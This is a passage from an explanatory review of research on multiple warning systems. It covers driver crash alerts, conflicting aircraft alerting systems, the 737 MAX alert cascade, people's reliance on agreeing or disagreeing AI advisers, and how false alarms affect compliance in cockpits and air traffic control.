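The difference in time was the only significant one among several measures, and only just (p = 0.048). Neither the number of drivers who steered back nor the number who looked left differed reliably. Drivers moved almost as far into the next lane with two alerts (75 cm) as with one (83 cm). The researchers had no instrument to measure the distance to the other car, so they could not tell whether steering back sooner left more room. The person who timed the manoeuvres from video also knew which alerts each driver had received.

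Practice could explain much of the benefit. Shortly before the emergency, every driver had heard the lane-change alert four times and practised returning quickly to the original lane each time, so they already knew what to do when it sounded in the emergency. A driver who had never heard the alert, or had heard it mostly when there was no danger, might react less well.

About six minutes later, many drivers could not remember the alerts. Of the 13 who had heard two, seven remembered both, four remembered one and two remembered none. This makes it risky to judge warnings by asking people about them after a crash. It also suggests that an alert can speed up a driver's response even if the driver barely notices it, although these drivers may have noticed the alerts and then forgotten them.

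### Messages just before a warning

A less urgent message can arrive a fraction of a second before a crash warning, a much shorter gap than the three seconds in the two-screen experiment. The message would probably delay the driver's response to the warning because, according to the central bottleneck hypothesis, people can choose only one response at a time, so a second choice has to wait until the first is finished.

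*Driver-Vehicle Interfaces for Advanced Crash Warning Systems* (Lerner, Singer and colleagues, 2015), another NHTSA report, describes earlier evidence for this. Levy, Pashler and Boer (2006) gave drivers an easy choice task up to 0.35 seconds before the car ahead braked. The task delayed their braking by about a sixth of a second, or more than 16 feet at 65 mph. Wiese and Lee (2004) found that an email alert slowed drivers' reactions when it came 0.3 seconds before a collision warning. When it came one second before, drivers released the accelerator sooner than they did without it.

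The report's own experiments gave a more favourable result. In one, 36 drivers in a simulator drove at 55 mph behind a car that sometimes braked hard. The crash warning was either a pulsing tone or a brief jerk of the brakes. On some trials, a less urgent message about a curve, traffic or construction ahead came 0.15, 0.3 or 1 second before the crash warning. This message was either speech or a tone, and an icon always accompanied it.

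Drivers responded faster to a warning preceded by a spoken message than to a warning alone. A preceding tone also sped up their responses when the gap was one second, but it made no reliable difference at shorter gaps. In a second experiment, another 36 drivers had to read numbers from a screen off to their right as the emergency began. A preceding message helped these distracted drivers at almost every gap, although the report is inconsistent about how the length of the gap mattered.

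The type of message may explain why these results differ from those with emails. Unlike an email, "traffic ahead" gives the driver a reason to slow down. Lerner and colleagues saw that drivers often lifted their foot from the accelerator, or moved it to the brake, after a message even when no emergency followed. When a crash warning did follow, drivers may already have started the right response.

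Each drive in the first of the two experiments also contained six emergencies, so a driver who had already met several had reason to prepare when a message came on. Some of the distracted drivers reacted even to the sound that introduced the number task. In ordinary driving, most messages about traffic or curves come without an emergency, so this preparation would probably fade. Lerner and colleagues call the findings highly tentative.

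In the second experiment, 72% of the distracted drivers hit the car ahead when it braked and they got no alert. With a crash warning, 8% hit it when the warning was a tone and 14% when it was a brake jerk. The warnings don't account for the whole difference, because the emergency without an alert always came in the warm-up drive, when drivers were less prepared. Still, the difference is much larger than any effect of the messages that came before a warning.

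### One warning through two senses

A car can also give the same warning through two senses at once, which adds a signal but not a source. In *Advanced driver assistance systems*, Biondi, Strayer and colleagues (2017) tested this with 22 students in a simulator. The car ahead slowed from 65 to 30 mph with its brake lights disabled. When a collision was less than five seconds away, the driver received a beep, a vibration in both palms, the two together, or no warning.

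| Warning | Average time to brake | In a second experiment, with varying traffic |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.77 s | 1.61 s |
| Vibration | 0.88 s | 0.81 s |
| Sound | 0.80 s | 0.72 s |
| Sound and vibration | 0.63 s | 0.57 s |

Drivers responded almost a second sooner with a sound than with no warning, and adding a vibration saved a further 0.17 seconds. The benefit of the sound is probably larger than it would be on most roads, because drivers could not see any brake lights and had to notice the car ahead looking bigger.

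In the second experiment, with another 22 students, dense traffic slowed responses to a sound alone from 0.64 to 0.81 seconds but had no measurable effect on responses to sound and vibration together. Phone conversations slowed responses to every type of warning. Biondi and colleagues suggest that two signals help a driver notice a warning but cannot remove the delay a conversation causes in deciding what to do.

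Two signals worked well here because they started together, came from one system and called for one action, so drivers had no second message to interpret. They could respond to whichever signal they noticed first, which would make the average response faster even if the two signals did not reinforce each other. But if a beep came from one monitor and a vibration from another, the driver would have to work out whether they meant one hazard or two.

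The combined warning was no more frustrating than a sound or a vibration alone, although in the first experiment it was more frustrating than no warning. But none of these warnings was false. Biondi and colleagues recommend keeping combined warnings for emergencies, partly because too many warnings from different systems could distract drivers.

### Drivers who ignore warnings or switch them off

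People who take part in an experiment have agreed to put up with the warnings, but a car's owner may try to ignore them or turn them off. In the earlier example of two independent collision sensors, the second sensor does more harm than good if it annoys more than 9.1% of drivers into turning both off, even if everyone else responds as before. Drivers who turn off only the second sensor have the same protection as before it was added.

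Some drivers dislike even a single system. Biondi and colleagues describe a simulator study by Dijksterhuis and colleagues (2012) in which a windshield display showed drivers their position in the lane. The display made their lane position steadier, but 39% said they tried to ignore it as much as possible. In a study by Adell and colleagues (2008), sound warnings reduced speeding but also annoyed drivers. Biondi and colleagues note that such annoyance may lead drivers to stop using a system.

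Neither study compared one system with several, so neither shows that an extra system makes drivers more likely to give up on warnings. They do show that a warning can improve driving even when drivers dislike it. That would look like a success in a short experiment, but the benefit might not last in a car where drivers can turn the warning off.

Drivers' preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. Ho found that drivers preferred distinct alarms to a master alarm, although they performed no better with them. In the experiment with the cardboard box, 11 drivers swerved left again on a second run and were asked to compare the arrangements. Seven preferred two alerts, two preferred one and two gave no preference. One driver who preferred a single alert said "all the noises freak me out". A designer might reasonably choose distinct alarms even if they save no time, because a driver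 who likes them may be more willing to leave them on.

In real traffic, a count of unanswered warnings can include drivers who never heard them as well as drivers who chose to ignore them. Lerner and colleagues found that people often failed to notice warnings at 65 decibels when they were listening to music or had the front windows down. Warnings at 75 decibels were much easier to notice. They also describe research in which drivers had trouble working out whether a car had a particular warning system and whether it was on, and reading the owner's manual helped only a little. A driver who wrongly believed that a system was on might take the lack of a warning as reassurance.

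None of the experiments in this section measured whether drivers would switch a system off. Measuring this would require months of records from people's own cars, including which systems were on, how often each one sounded and how many of its alerts were false.

### Why the results differ

| Comparison | Alerts per driver | Effect on the response |
|---|---|---|
| One alarm sound or four (Cummings and colleagues) | Same | No difference |
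| Few or many false alarms (Cummings and colleagues) | Same | More needless reactions, some slower responses |
| One screen or two (Lerner and colleagues, 2014) | Same | Probably slower with two |
| One or two alerts in an emergency (Lerner and colleagues, 2014) | One more | Faster |
| A message before a warning (Lerner and colleagues, 2015) | One more | Often faster |
| One sense or two (Biondi and colleagues) | Same | Faster |

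An extra signal helped when it gave the driver something useful at the right moment. The lane-change alert drew attention to a car a busy driver might not have seen. A message about traffic ahead gave drivers a reason to start slowing down, and a vibration made a beep harder to miss. Distinct alarms also added information, but drivers could get most of it by looking at the road.

The second screen gave drivers no new information, because a single screen could have shown the same messages. The two-screen experiment is therefore a good measure of the drawbacks of watching two sources, but it does not measure the benefits. The experiment with the box has the reverse problem, because its second alert was true, relevant and well practised, and drivers had no time to grow tired of it. A real second monitor would bring both drawbacks and benefits, so neither experiment alone shows the overall effect.

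The results also depend on which response is measured. How quickly a driver honks at an imaginary hazard shows how quickly they recognise a warning, while how quickly they steer away from a car also depends on what they can see. A driver could take 0.3 seconds longer to recognise a warning and make up the time by finding the real hazard faster.

Even if all of the roughly 20 missed warnings in the two-screen experiment fell on the 31 or so drivers who had two sources, those drivers would have missed only about 5% of their warnings. In a rough comparison with the break-even calculation, that is within the 9.1% margin for an independent second sensor, but above the 2.2% margin for one that mostly misses the same hazards as the first. Slower responses would narrow the margin further if they came too late to prevent a crash.

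This comparison favors the second monitor because every urgent warning in the two-screen experiment called for a response, so drivers could not develop a cry-wolf effect. Only Cummings and colleagues included many false alarms, and they did not vary the number of sources. Even in their worse condition, a quarter of the alerts were true, a larger share than for the single collision sensor in the earlier example. Drivers also met eight real hazards in one drive. Someone who almost never meets a real hazard has much less reason to keep responding just in case.

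## Alerts that confirm each other and alerts that conflict

None of the driving experiments had two monitors disagree about the same hazard. When two monitors seem to disagree, the person has to work out whether they really do, which one to believe and how to respond, often within seconds. Agreement can cause trouble too, because people tend to follow two sources that agree even when both are wrong.

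### Ways to run two monitors on one hazard

Kuchar describes three ways to run aircraft alerting systems that overlap. In one, simultaneous operation, both systems monitor the same hazard all the time, as the terrain warning systems GPWS and EGPWS do. One system can detect what the other misses, and adding an independent system may be easier to certify than changing an existing one. But when only one of them sounds, the pilot needs a way to decide which to trust.

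In complete inhibition, only one system works at a time. TCAS would give nuisance alerts during approaches to closely spaced parallel runways, so a specialised system could take over when the approach begins. The pilot would then never hear both at once. But if TCAS sounded just before the switch and the new system detected no threat, the alert would stop even though the other aircraft was still just as close.

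In partitioned operation, both systems run, but each hazard is assigned to only one of them. The specialised system would track the aircraft on the parallel approach while TCAS tracked all other traffic. The two could not give conflicting alerts about the same aircraft, but they could command incompatible manoeuvres to avoid two different ones. Tracking of an aircraft might also switch back and forth between the systems, and the pilot would have to remember which one was responsible for it.

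Conflicts also depend on what the alerts tell the pilot to do. If both systems give identical instructions, the pilot has less to interpret but cannot tell whether one system or two detected the hazard. Of the two terrain systems, EGPWS describes the situation and GPWS issues the commands. If both systems issue commands, one may call for a climb while the other calls for a descent. Even commands that sound compatible can clash. A parallel-approach system might rely on the pilot making a climbing turn, whereas TCAS calculates its climb assuming the aircraft doesn't turn.

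### Conflicts between monitors that both work

In *Dissonance between multiple alerting systems. I. Modeling and analysis*, Song and Kuchar (2003) use "dissonance" to mean conflicting information from different alerting systems. They identify two major causes, sensor error and differences in logic. An invented example, based on a two-threshold diagram by Kuchar, shows how hard it can be to tell the two causes apart.

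A ferry is heading toward a reef. Monitor A sounds when the reef is less than 10 minutes away at the current speed, and monitor B sounds when it is less than 3 km away.

| Ferry's speed | A sounds at | B sounds at | Order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 km/h | 5 km | 3 km | A first, by 4 minutes |
| 18 km/h | 3 km | 3 km | Together |
| 12 km/h | 2 km | 3 km | B first, by 5 minutes |

Both monitors measure perfectly here and disagree only because their rules differ. When the ferry is 4 km from the reef and travelling at 30 km/h, A sounds and B is silent. B's silence is no reason to doubt A, because B would be silent at that distance with or without a reef ahead.

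Suppose the ferry is travelling at 30 km/h but A's speed sensor reads 12 km/h. B sounds at 3 km and A at 2 km, the same order as in a slow approach with working sensors. But when A sounds, the crew has only four minutes left instead of the ten it would have at 12 km/h. The crew cannot detect the fault from the order of the alerts unless it also knows the ferry's true speed.

One alert can even stop and the other start while the crew is doing the right thing. At 30 km/h, A sounds 5 km from the reef and the crew slows to 15 km/h. At 4 km the reef is 16 minutes away, so A has gone silent, but at 3 km B starts to sound. Kuchar was particularly concerned about cases where one system raises its hazard level as the other lowers it, because the pilot has to work out which trend is correct. Here both are correct, because the ferry is closer to the reef but has more time to reach it than when A sounded.

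Some alerts seem to conflict only because the operator doesn't know the monitors' rules. A crew that knew both rules would expect A to sound alone at high speed, while a crew that didn't would think the monitors disagreed. Similarly, Kuchar notes that pilots trained on both terrain systems don't regard an EGPWS alert on its own as abnormal. Training can prevent this confusion, but not conflicts caused by a faulty sensor.

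Many conflicts are harmless. Song's thesis, *Modeling, analyzing, and mitigating dissonance between alerting systems* (2002), develops a method for finding the ones that could lead to disaster. She applied it to TCAS and a proposed system called Airborne Conflict Management, and worked out conditions that the new system's manoeuvres must meet to avoid conflict with TCAS. Designers can use such a method to find where a dangerous conflict is possible, but they still need experiments to find out what a pilot would do in one.

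### Pilots who disagree with an alert

A pilot with a traffic display can act as a second monitor, judging independently when another aircraft is too close. TCAS makes little allowance for that judgment. It is designed for a pilot who responds to a command within five seconds, pulls up or pushes over at a quarter of a g, and holds the commanded vertical speed while it is displayed. It also coordinates the two aircraft so that one climbs while the other descends, and a pilot who does something else may disrupt the maneuver for both.

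*Pilot Non-Conformance to Alerting System Commands During Closely Spaced Parallel Approaches* (Pritchett and Hansman, 1997) cites questionnaires in which pilots reported deliberately not following the manoeuvre TCAS commanded in 24.7% of the cases where they received one.

Pritchett and Hansman ran three simulator experiments to find out why. In the first, pilots delayed or departed from the commanded manoeuvre in over 40% of cases, and they were worse at avoiding collisions when they did. The departures may not fully explain the worse results, because pilots may have been more likely to depart from the command in difficult cases. In the second, people's choices of when to react and which way to go were consistent with different strategies from those automatic systems use. Like the ferry crew that didn't know the monitors' rules, a pilot who checks an alert against the display may therefore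 reject it even though the alert is sound and the display is accurate.

In Pritchett and Hansman's third experiment, people reacted more consistently when the display showed the criteria behind the alerts. *Designing situation displays to promote conformance to automatic alerts* (2001) reports a test of the same idea. Some displays made the reason for an alert clear, while others encouraged the pilot to judge the situation on a different basis. Whether a display matched the basis for the alerts significantly affected how well people detected collisions and how often they agreed with the alerts.

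When the display matches the alert, however, the pilot judges traffic by the alert's own criteria. This makes the pilot more likely to act on a true alert but less likely to catch a false one, just as two sensors with overlapping errors are less likely to reveal each other's mistakes. The tradeoff seems good when the alert is much more accurate than the pilot and there is no time to check it.

### One fault that sets off many alerts

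A single bad sensor can set off several alerts that seem to concern different problems. This happened before two Boeing 737 MAX 8 crashes: Lion Air flight 610 in October 2018, which killed all 189 people on board, and Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 in March 2019, which killed all 157. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) examined the alerts the crews received in *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process* (2019).

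On both flights, the left angle-of-attack sensor, which measures the angle at which the aircraft meets the air, read far too high. Its reading differed from the right sensor's by about 20° on the Lion Air flight and 59° on the Ethiopian one. The captain's control column shook, which normally warns of a stall. The left airspeed and altitude displays no longer matched the right ones, which caused two more alerts. The Ethiopian crew also received a master caution, the general signal that something needs attention.

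The same bad reading activated MCAS, an automatic function that pushed the nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on the tail. Pilots could reverse this with switches on the control wheel, but MCAS could act again five seconds later. On the Lion Air flight, the stabiliser moved nose-down automatically more than 20 times in about six minutes.

None of the alerts the NTSB lists identified the faulty sensor. They all resulted from one fault, so they did not confirm each other, and each could lead the crew to a different checklist. The most useful procedure was the runaway stabiliser procedure, in which the crew uses two switches to cut electric power to the stabiliser and then trims the aircraft by hand.

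In its safety assessment, Boeing rated unintended MCAS activation as "major", a category below "hazardous" and "catastrophic". Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it assumed that pilots would readily recognise the problem, act immediately to relieve the force on the controls and follow procedures they had memorised. Boeing checked the rating in a simulator by moving the stabiliser as MCAS would, but it did not simulate the faulty sensor. The test pilots therefore felt the nose drop without the shaking column or the airspeed and altitude alerts that the accident crews also faced.

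The NTSB concluded that Boeing, in its assumptions about how pilots would respond, had not adequately considered the effect of multiple alerts. It compared the 737 MAX crashes with the 2009 crash of Air France flight 447, in which blocked airspeed probes set off a series of failure messages. French investigators found that those messages did not help the crew diagnose the fault quickly or match it to the right procedure.

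Alerts probably explain only part of what happened on the MAX. On the Lion Air aircraft's previous flight, a different crew had faced the same sensor fault, shaking column and disagreement alerts. They worked through three checklists, cut off power to the stabiliser and landed safely. After the Lion Air crash, the FAA issued an emergency directive that described the effects of a bad sensor reading and told pilots to keep the stabiliser's power cut off for the rest of the flight. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches, and the flight data suggest that they used them. But the aircraft was still badly out of trim, and they had to keep pulling on the controls. The data suggest that they had restored power by about half a minute before impact, and MCAS then activated again. The crew had apparently identified the right procedure despite the alerts, but they still could not recover.

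In seven recommendations, the NTSB asked the FAA to require manufacturers of the MAX and other airliners to consider every alert that might accompany a failure when they assume that pilots will respond correctly. It also asked for better methods of testing such assumptions, and for cockpit tools that direct a crew to the most urgent action when several alerts sound together.

### When agreement makes people act

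When several sources clearly point to the same action, people are much more likely to take it. Tsuchiya and Baba (2026) measured this with AI advisers in *More Isn't Always Better*. In their first study, 260 people in Japan each made 50 predictions of one kind: whether someone earned over $50,000, whether a defendant would reoffend, or whether a speed dater would want a second meeting. They gave an answer, saw predictions from one, three or five AIs, and could then change their answer. Each AI was right in exactly 70% of cases, compared with about 64% for people before they saw any advice.

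The study lets readers distinguish over-reliance, which is following wrong advice, from under-reliance, which is rejecting correct advice. The table covers cases in which a person with three AI advisers first gave an answer that differed from the majority's.

| Task | Advisers | Switched to a correct majority | Gave up a correct answer for a wrong majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| Income | All agreed | 90% | 79% |
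| Income | Split 2–1 | 46% | 40% |
| Reoffending | All agreed | 54% | 58% |
| Reoffending | Split 2–1 | 31% | 25% |
| Dating | All agreed | 59% | 68% |
| Dating | Split 2–1 | 37% | 35% |

Agreement among the advisers reduced under-reliance but greatly increased over-reliance. In these cases of initial disagreement, final answers were only six to nine percentage points more accurate when the advisers were unanimous.

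Giving unanimous advice more weight is still reasonable. If the three AIs made independent errors, a unanimous panel would be right about 93% of the time. A 2–1 majority would be right 70% of the time, the same as one AI alone, because the dissenting AI cancels out one of the other two. But these AIs were decision trees from a single model, trained on the same 500 cases, so they probably shared some mistakes, and people could not know how many.

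Adding more advisers also soon stopped helping. People were more accurate with three AIs than with one on the income task (73.7% against 70.6%) and the dating task, but not reliably so on the reoffending task. Five AIs gave no further benefit, and when they split 3–2, their advice did not significantly improve people's accuracy on any task. Tsuchiya and Baba attribute this to confusion, but the cases that divided the AIs may simply have been harder.

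An AI that agrees with a person's own view can influence them as much as two AIs that agree with each other. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) studied teams that answered questions with advice from two AIs. The teams gave up a correct answer for a wrong one only 1.7% of the time overall, but more than 10% of the time when both AIs agreed on the wrong answer. They missed 3.9% of their chances to adopt a correct answer from an AI overall, but 64.5% when one AI had agreed with their own wrong answer.

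The last result may be the most worrying for warnings, because someone who already thinks nothing is wrong may treat one monitor's silence as confirmation and dismiss an alert from another. But the comparison with alerts is rough. The participants received advice on every question and could take their time weighing it, whereas alerts interrupt people and usually concern rare events.

### What a second opinion does to trust in the first

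In the experiments just described, people had often chosen an answer before they saw any advice. But monitor users often see the monitor's verdict first and then get a second one. Lu, Wang and Yin (2024), in *Does More Advice Help?*, tested this arrangement with online workers, who judged whether 20 film reviews were positive or negative. An AI gave its verdict on every review and was right on 15.

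In the first experiment, with 428 people, some saw only the AI's verdict. The others also saw a second opinion from a fellow worker who agreed with the AI 77%, about half, or 30% of the time. All three kinds of second opinion reduced over-reliance and increased under-reliance. When the second opinion came from the workers who agreed most often, over-reliance fell by 12 percentage points and under-reliance rose by 6.

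Overall accuracy still works out about 1.6 points lower, because the AI was right three times as often as it was wrong, which left three times as many chances for under-reliance as for over-reliance. That difference is too small for the experiment to establish. By the same arithmetic, this second opinion would improve accuracy only if the AI were right less than about 66% of the time. Adding a second opinion that questions the first monitor therefore helps most when the first monitor is poor.

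The second opinions were also a weak guide to when the AI was wrong. Lu and colleagues report how often they agreed with the AI, separately for its correct and incorrect verdicts. Those rates give the following shares.

| Second opinion from workers who | AI right when they agreed with it | AI right when they disagreed |
|---|---|---|
| Usually agreed with the AI | 80% | 57% |
| Agreed about half the time | 77% | 73% |
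| Seldom agreed | 78% | 74% |

Disagreement from the last two groups was almost worthless as evidence that the AI was wrong. The workers who seldom agreed with the AI were right only 42% of the time, which is worse than guessing. Yet people relied on the AI least when they saw this group's opinions. They seem to have treated any disagreement as a reason to doubt the AI, without working out how often the workers were right. A bad monitor that often contradicts a good one could likewise make people rely less on the good one.

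Agreement did not increase people's reliance on the AI in Lu and colleagues' experiment. This differs from Tsuchiya and Baba's result, but they compared unanimous panels with divided ones, while Lu and colleagues compared an AI that had support with an AI on its own. People already followed the lone AI most of the time, which left less room for an increase.

In a second experiment with 516 people, Lu and colleagues labeled the same second opinions as coming from either a person or another AI. The label did not significantly affect reliance. In two of the four groups that received a second opinion, accuracy was significantly lower than without one.

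The third experiment let 336 people request a second opinion when they wanted one. Just over a third of those with the option did. Some of these opinions came from workers who usually agreed with the AI. Lu and colleagues matched the 31 people who had requested opinions from those workers with similar people who had no option to ask. Over-reliance was 47% among those who asked, against 61% in the matched group, and under-reliance did not rise significantly. This is promising but tentative, because the groups were small and people chose whether to ask. Those who asked were also only slightly more likely to do so when the AI was wrong (51%) than when it was right (47%).

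People may have trouble using disagreement even within a single source. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) tested splitting one AI's advice into parts that could disagree. The AI was right 75% of the time, and people who overrode it were more than twice as likely to introduce an error as to correct one. The presentation of the advice changed how often people agreed with the AI, but hardly changed their ability to tell good advice from bad.

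Results from professional readers in breast screening are more encouraging. Two readers assess each scan, and disagreements can go to arbitration. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* compared AI and human first readers. When the first reader was wrong, the second reader's odds of reaching the correct decision were about twice as high if the first reader was an AI. Final accuracy was still lower with the AI (80.8% against 85.0%) because it raised more false alarms at the chosen threshold. Second readers also dismissed a few cancers that the AI had correctly flagged.

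Arbitration spares the second reader from settling every conflict alone, but it takes more staff time. In an earlier trial that the study describes, replacing one of two radiologists with AI left cancer detection about the same but increased arbitration by 38%. A clinic could avoid arbitration by applying the either rule from the collision-sensor example and recalling every woman whom either reader flags, but it would then recall more healthy women.

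## How people learn to discount alerts and to lean on other checks

People who work with a monitor for weeks learn roughly how often it is right. They may start to discount its alerts, or stop checking for hazards themselves because the monitor or a colleague already does. Meyer distinguishes between compliance, which means acting on alerts, and reliance, which means assuming there is no hazard when the monitor is silent. In his account, compliance should depend on the share of alerts that are true, and reliance on the share of silences that are correct, called the negative predictive value.

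The two shares can be very different. Only 15.4% of the alerts from the single collision sensor in the earlier example were true. But only 10 of the 9,415 events on which it stayed silent were hazards, so its silence was right 99.9% of the time. A driver could reasonably doubt the sensor's alerts while still relying on its silence.

### False alarms can damage both habits

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether people treat the two separately. The 32 students used a joystick to follow a moving target while watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a key when the gauge left its safe range, which happened on half of the 30-second trials. One group had no alerts. For the others, a voice announced these failures with perfect accuracy, with many false alarms or with many misses, and the students knew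 which kind of error to expect.

| Aid | Failures announced, of 40 | False alarms, of 40 normal trials | Average response time after a true alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 0.91 s (same trials, no alert) |
| Perfect | 40 | 0 | 0.41 s |
| Many misses | 8 | 0 | 0.37 s |
| Many false alarms | 40 | 32 | 1.69 s |

Frequent misses did not reduce compliance. Students responded to alerts from the aid that missed most failures as fast as they did to alerts from the perfect aid. When the aid gave many false alarms, they took about four times as long, and longer than students with no aid. This cry-wolf effect was mostly a delay, since they still accepted 93% of the true alerts and only 35% of the false ones, probably because they checked the gauge first.

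False alarms also reduced reliance, which Meyer's account does not predict. The aid with many false alarms never missed a failure, so students could have ignored the gauge until the aid alerted them. Yet even before any alert or failure, students with this aid had an average tracking error of 243, compared with roughly 100 to 130 for those with a perfect aid or no aid. Students whose aid often missed failures averaged 182, although the difference between the two imperfect aids could be due to chance.

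Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are easier to notice than misses, so people may conclude that the aid is unreliable in general. Students may also have looked at the gauge early to prepare for an alert, which made some sense because the aid gave one on nine trials out of ten and almost half of its alerts were false. Dixon and colleagues doubt this explanation because early looks should have made responses faster. The experiment had about eight students in each group, too few to settle the reason. However, Manzey, Gérard and Wiczorek (2014), in *Decision-making and response strategies in interaction with alarms*, cite two other studies in which false alarms also harmed both habits.

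Lower reliance on a monitor can help. A driver who looks at the road more because the sensor keeps giving false alarms may catch a hazard that the sensor misses. But for someone with other work to do, the extra checking takes time away from that work even when the monitor is silent.

### Responding to about the share of alerts that are true

A person who cannot check an alert must still decide whether to act on it. Bliss and colleagues found that only about 10% of their students were consistent, answering either every alert or none. The other 90% answered roughly the share of alerts they expected to be true, a pattern called probability matching. For example, someone who expects three quarters of the alerts to be true answers about three quarters of them.

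Matching works badly if the person cannot tell which alerts are true. With the single collision sensor, a driver who uses matching responds to 15.4% of both the 90 true alerts and the 495 false ones. The driver responds to 14 real hazards, ignores 76, and brakes needlessly 76 times. This driver is right on 74% of alerts, compared with 84.6% for a driver who ignores them all.

Counting right decisions treats a needless brake as equal to a crash, so we need a cost for each. Write p for the share of alerts that are true and q for the share that the driver answers. Suppose ignoring a true alert costs C times as much as answering a false one. Then:

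average cost per alert = q × (1 − p) + (1 − q) × p × C

For any given p and C, this is a straight line in q, so it is lowest at one end, where the driver answers all alerts or none. Answering all of them is better when C is greater than (1 − p)/p, which is 5.5 for the single sensor. Matching is then worse than always answering, and when C is below 5.5 it is worse than never answering. It is never worse than both, which gives some protection to a driver who doesn't know p or C.

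Suppose braking needlessly does one unit of harm and ignoring a true alert does 100. Over the 10,000 events, always responding does 495 units of harm and never responding does 9,000. Matching, or responding to alerts only as often as they are true, does about 7,700, which is most of the harm of having no sensor.

Matching also changes the value of a second sensor.

| | One sensor | Either sensor fires | Both sensors fire |
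|---|---|---|---|
| True alerts | 90 | 99 | 81 |
| Share of alerts true | 15.4% | 9.3% | 76.6% |
| True alerts answered by matching | 14 | 9 | 62 |
| False alerts answered by matching | 76 | 90 | 19 |
| Always responding is best if C is above | 5.5 | 9.75 | 0.31 |

When either sensor can trigger an alert, adding the second sensor flags nine more hazards, but the matching driver responds to five fewer because the response rate falls by 40%. A fall of 9.1% would be enough to cancel the second sensor's benefit. The driver responds to the most hazards when both sensors must agree, even though that rule flags the fewest.

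This is probably too pessimistic for a real car, because drivers can look up. Drivers in the simulator study by Cummings and colleagues also reacted to more false alarms when false alarms were common. Other experiments suggest, too, that people don't always match. According to Manzey and colleagues, Getty and colleagues (1995) found that responses were mostly fast when at least 39% of alerts were true and clearly shifted to slow at 25%. That looks more like a threshold than a steady decline.

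When 15.4% of alerts are true, a driver who answers 15.4% of them could be answering exactly the true ones, and so making no mistakes, or could be guessing. The response rate alone cannot distinguish these two cases.

### Cockpit alerts with more false alarms

Wickens and Colcombe found mixed evidence that people respond more slowly after false alarms, although Manzey and colleagues cite the study as support for that claim. Twelve student pilots used a traffic alert with a high threshold and another twelve used one with a low threshold, while all did a tracking task that stood in for flying. Lowering the threshold did not significantly affect how quickly they responded to conflicts overall. Responses were about a second slower with the low threshold when the tracking task was easy and, less certainly, when the alert had three levels.

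Wickens and Colcombe conclude that pilots complied less with alerts when the threshold was lowered. But they also measured compliance by response speed, and with the simple two-level alert, pilots responded faster to correctly flagged conflicts at the low threshold. The pilots had little reason to lose trust, because the share of true alerts fell only from about 78% to 72%. Most monitors of rare hazards have a much lower share.

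Tracking error was about 11% lower with the low alert threshold. Wickens and Colcombe think pilots looked at the traffic display less because the alert missed fewer conflicts. But in Colcombe's dissertation, aids with more false alarms led to worse tracking. A lower threshold can have either effect because extra alerts interrupt the pilot, while fewer misses make it safer to look away from the traffic display.

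The balance depends partly on how many false alerts it takes to avoid each miss. In the simple version of Wickens and Colcombe's alert, lowering the threshold added six false alerts and removed six misses. In the collision-sensor example, the second sensor added about 52 false alerts for each miss it removed. Wickens and Colcombe warn against applying their result to systems in which most alerts are false.

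### What air traffic controllers do with false alerts

Air traffic controllers receive conflict alerts when two aircraft may come too close and minimum safe altitude warnings when an aircraft may be too low. In 2006, the NTSB cited 11 accident investigations in which controllers had not noticed one of these alerts or had not acted properly on it. Those accidents are consistent with a cry-wolf effect, but because the investigations began with accidents, they cannot show how often controllers respond well.

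In *Human Factors Analysis of Safety Alerts in Air Traffic Control*, Allendoerfer, Friedman-Berg and Pai (2007) studied ordinary operations instead, matching voice recordings to 607 conflict alerts and 178 altitude warnings from 22 US facilities. En route facilities handle aircraft between airports, and terminal facilities handle them near airports.

| | No response from the controller | Estimated to be unnecessary |
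|---|---|---|
| Conflict alerts, en route | 62% | 87% |
| Conflict alerts, terminal | 44% | 81% |
| Altitude warnings, en route | 91% | 97% |
| Altitude warnings, terminal | 61% | 87% |

The second column adds cases in which the controller had already acted. Among aircraft in conflict alerts that received a controller response, 67% received it before the alert. Adding 67% of the remaining 38% to the first column's 62% gives about 87%. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008), a later paper by the same researchers, used only the first column to estimate the share of unnecessary alerts.

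Many of the unanswered alerts needed no action from the controller. About half of the aircraft in en route conflict alerts were military or other special flights, which often fly close together by arrangement. Almost a third of en route conflict alerts lasted only one radar update, at most 12 seconds, which is too short for a controller's response to have taken effect. When controllers took their first action after a conflict alert, they typically did so more than a minute later, so they seem to have watched how the situation developed.

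However, the method cannot detect a cry-wolf effect. Allendoerfer and colleagues counted an alert as a nuisance if the controller did nothing and no operational error followed (such as aircraft coming closer together than the rules allow). If a controller overlooked a real danger that then passed by luck, the alert would therefore count as a nuisance. The wider sample of 2,053 alerts contained no operational errors, but a failure that happened once in 1,000 alerts could easily be absent from a sample of that size.

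Wickens, Rice and colleagues tested for the effect more directly in *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (2009). They used aircraft tracks to classify 495 conflict alerts as true or false, and found that 45% were false. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts that controllers did not answer, but they found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them late. As in the FAA study, controllers often changed an aircraft's path before the alert sounded. Wickens and colleagues concluded that the alert algorithms needed no substantial change, whereas Allendoerfer and colleagues had wanted the FAA to make reducing nuisance alerts a top priority.

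The disagreement depends partly on what counts as a good alert. The share of false alerts ranged from 28% to 58%, so at least 42% were true. That is above the level at which Getty and colleagues saw slow responses, so their result would not predict a cry-wolf effect here. But if a good alert has to tell the controller something new, the FAA study implies that only 13% to 19% of conflict alerts were good. The controllers' record suggests that a correct but redundant alert damages trust less than a false one, although neither study tested this.

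Allendoerfer and colleagues also argue that people do better without an alert that is less than 70% reliable. In Wickens and Colcombe's experiments, "75% reliable" meant that the system classified 75% of all aircraft correctly, including those that correctly triggered no alert. The collision sensor is 95% reliable by that definition, even though 85% of its alerts are false. A monitor can therefore be at least 70% reliable by this definition even if a high share of its alerts are nuisance alerts.

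Nuisance alerts can also do harm without making individual controllers less responsive. IFATCA (2025), the international federation of air traffic controllers' associations, reports that nuisance alerts have led some air traffic service providers to switch off their safety systems completely. A study of controllers' responses would not measure this harm, because controllers would have no alerts to respond to.

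### Why people who can see the situation may be spared

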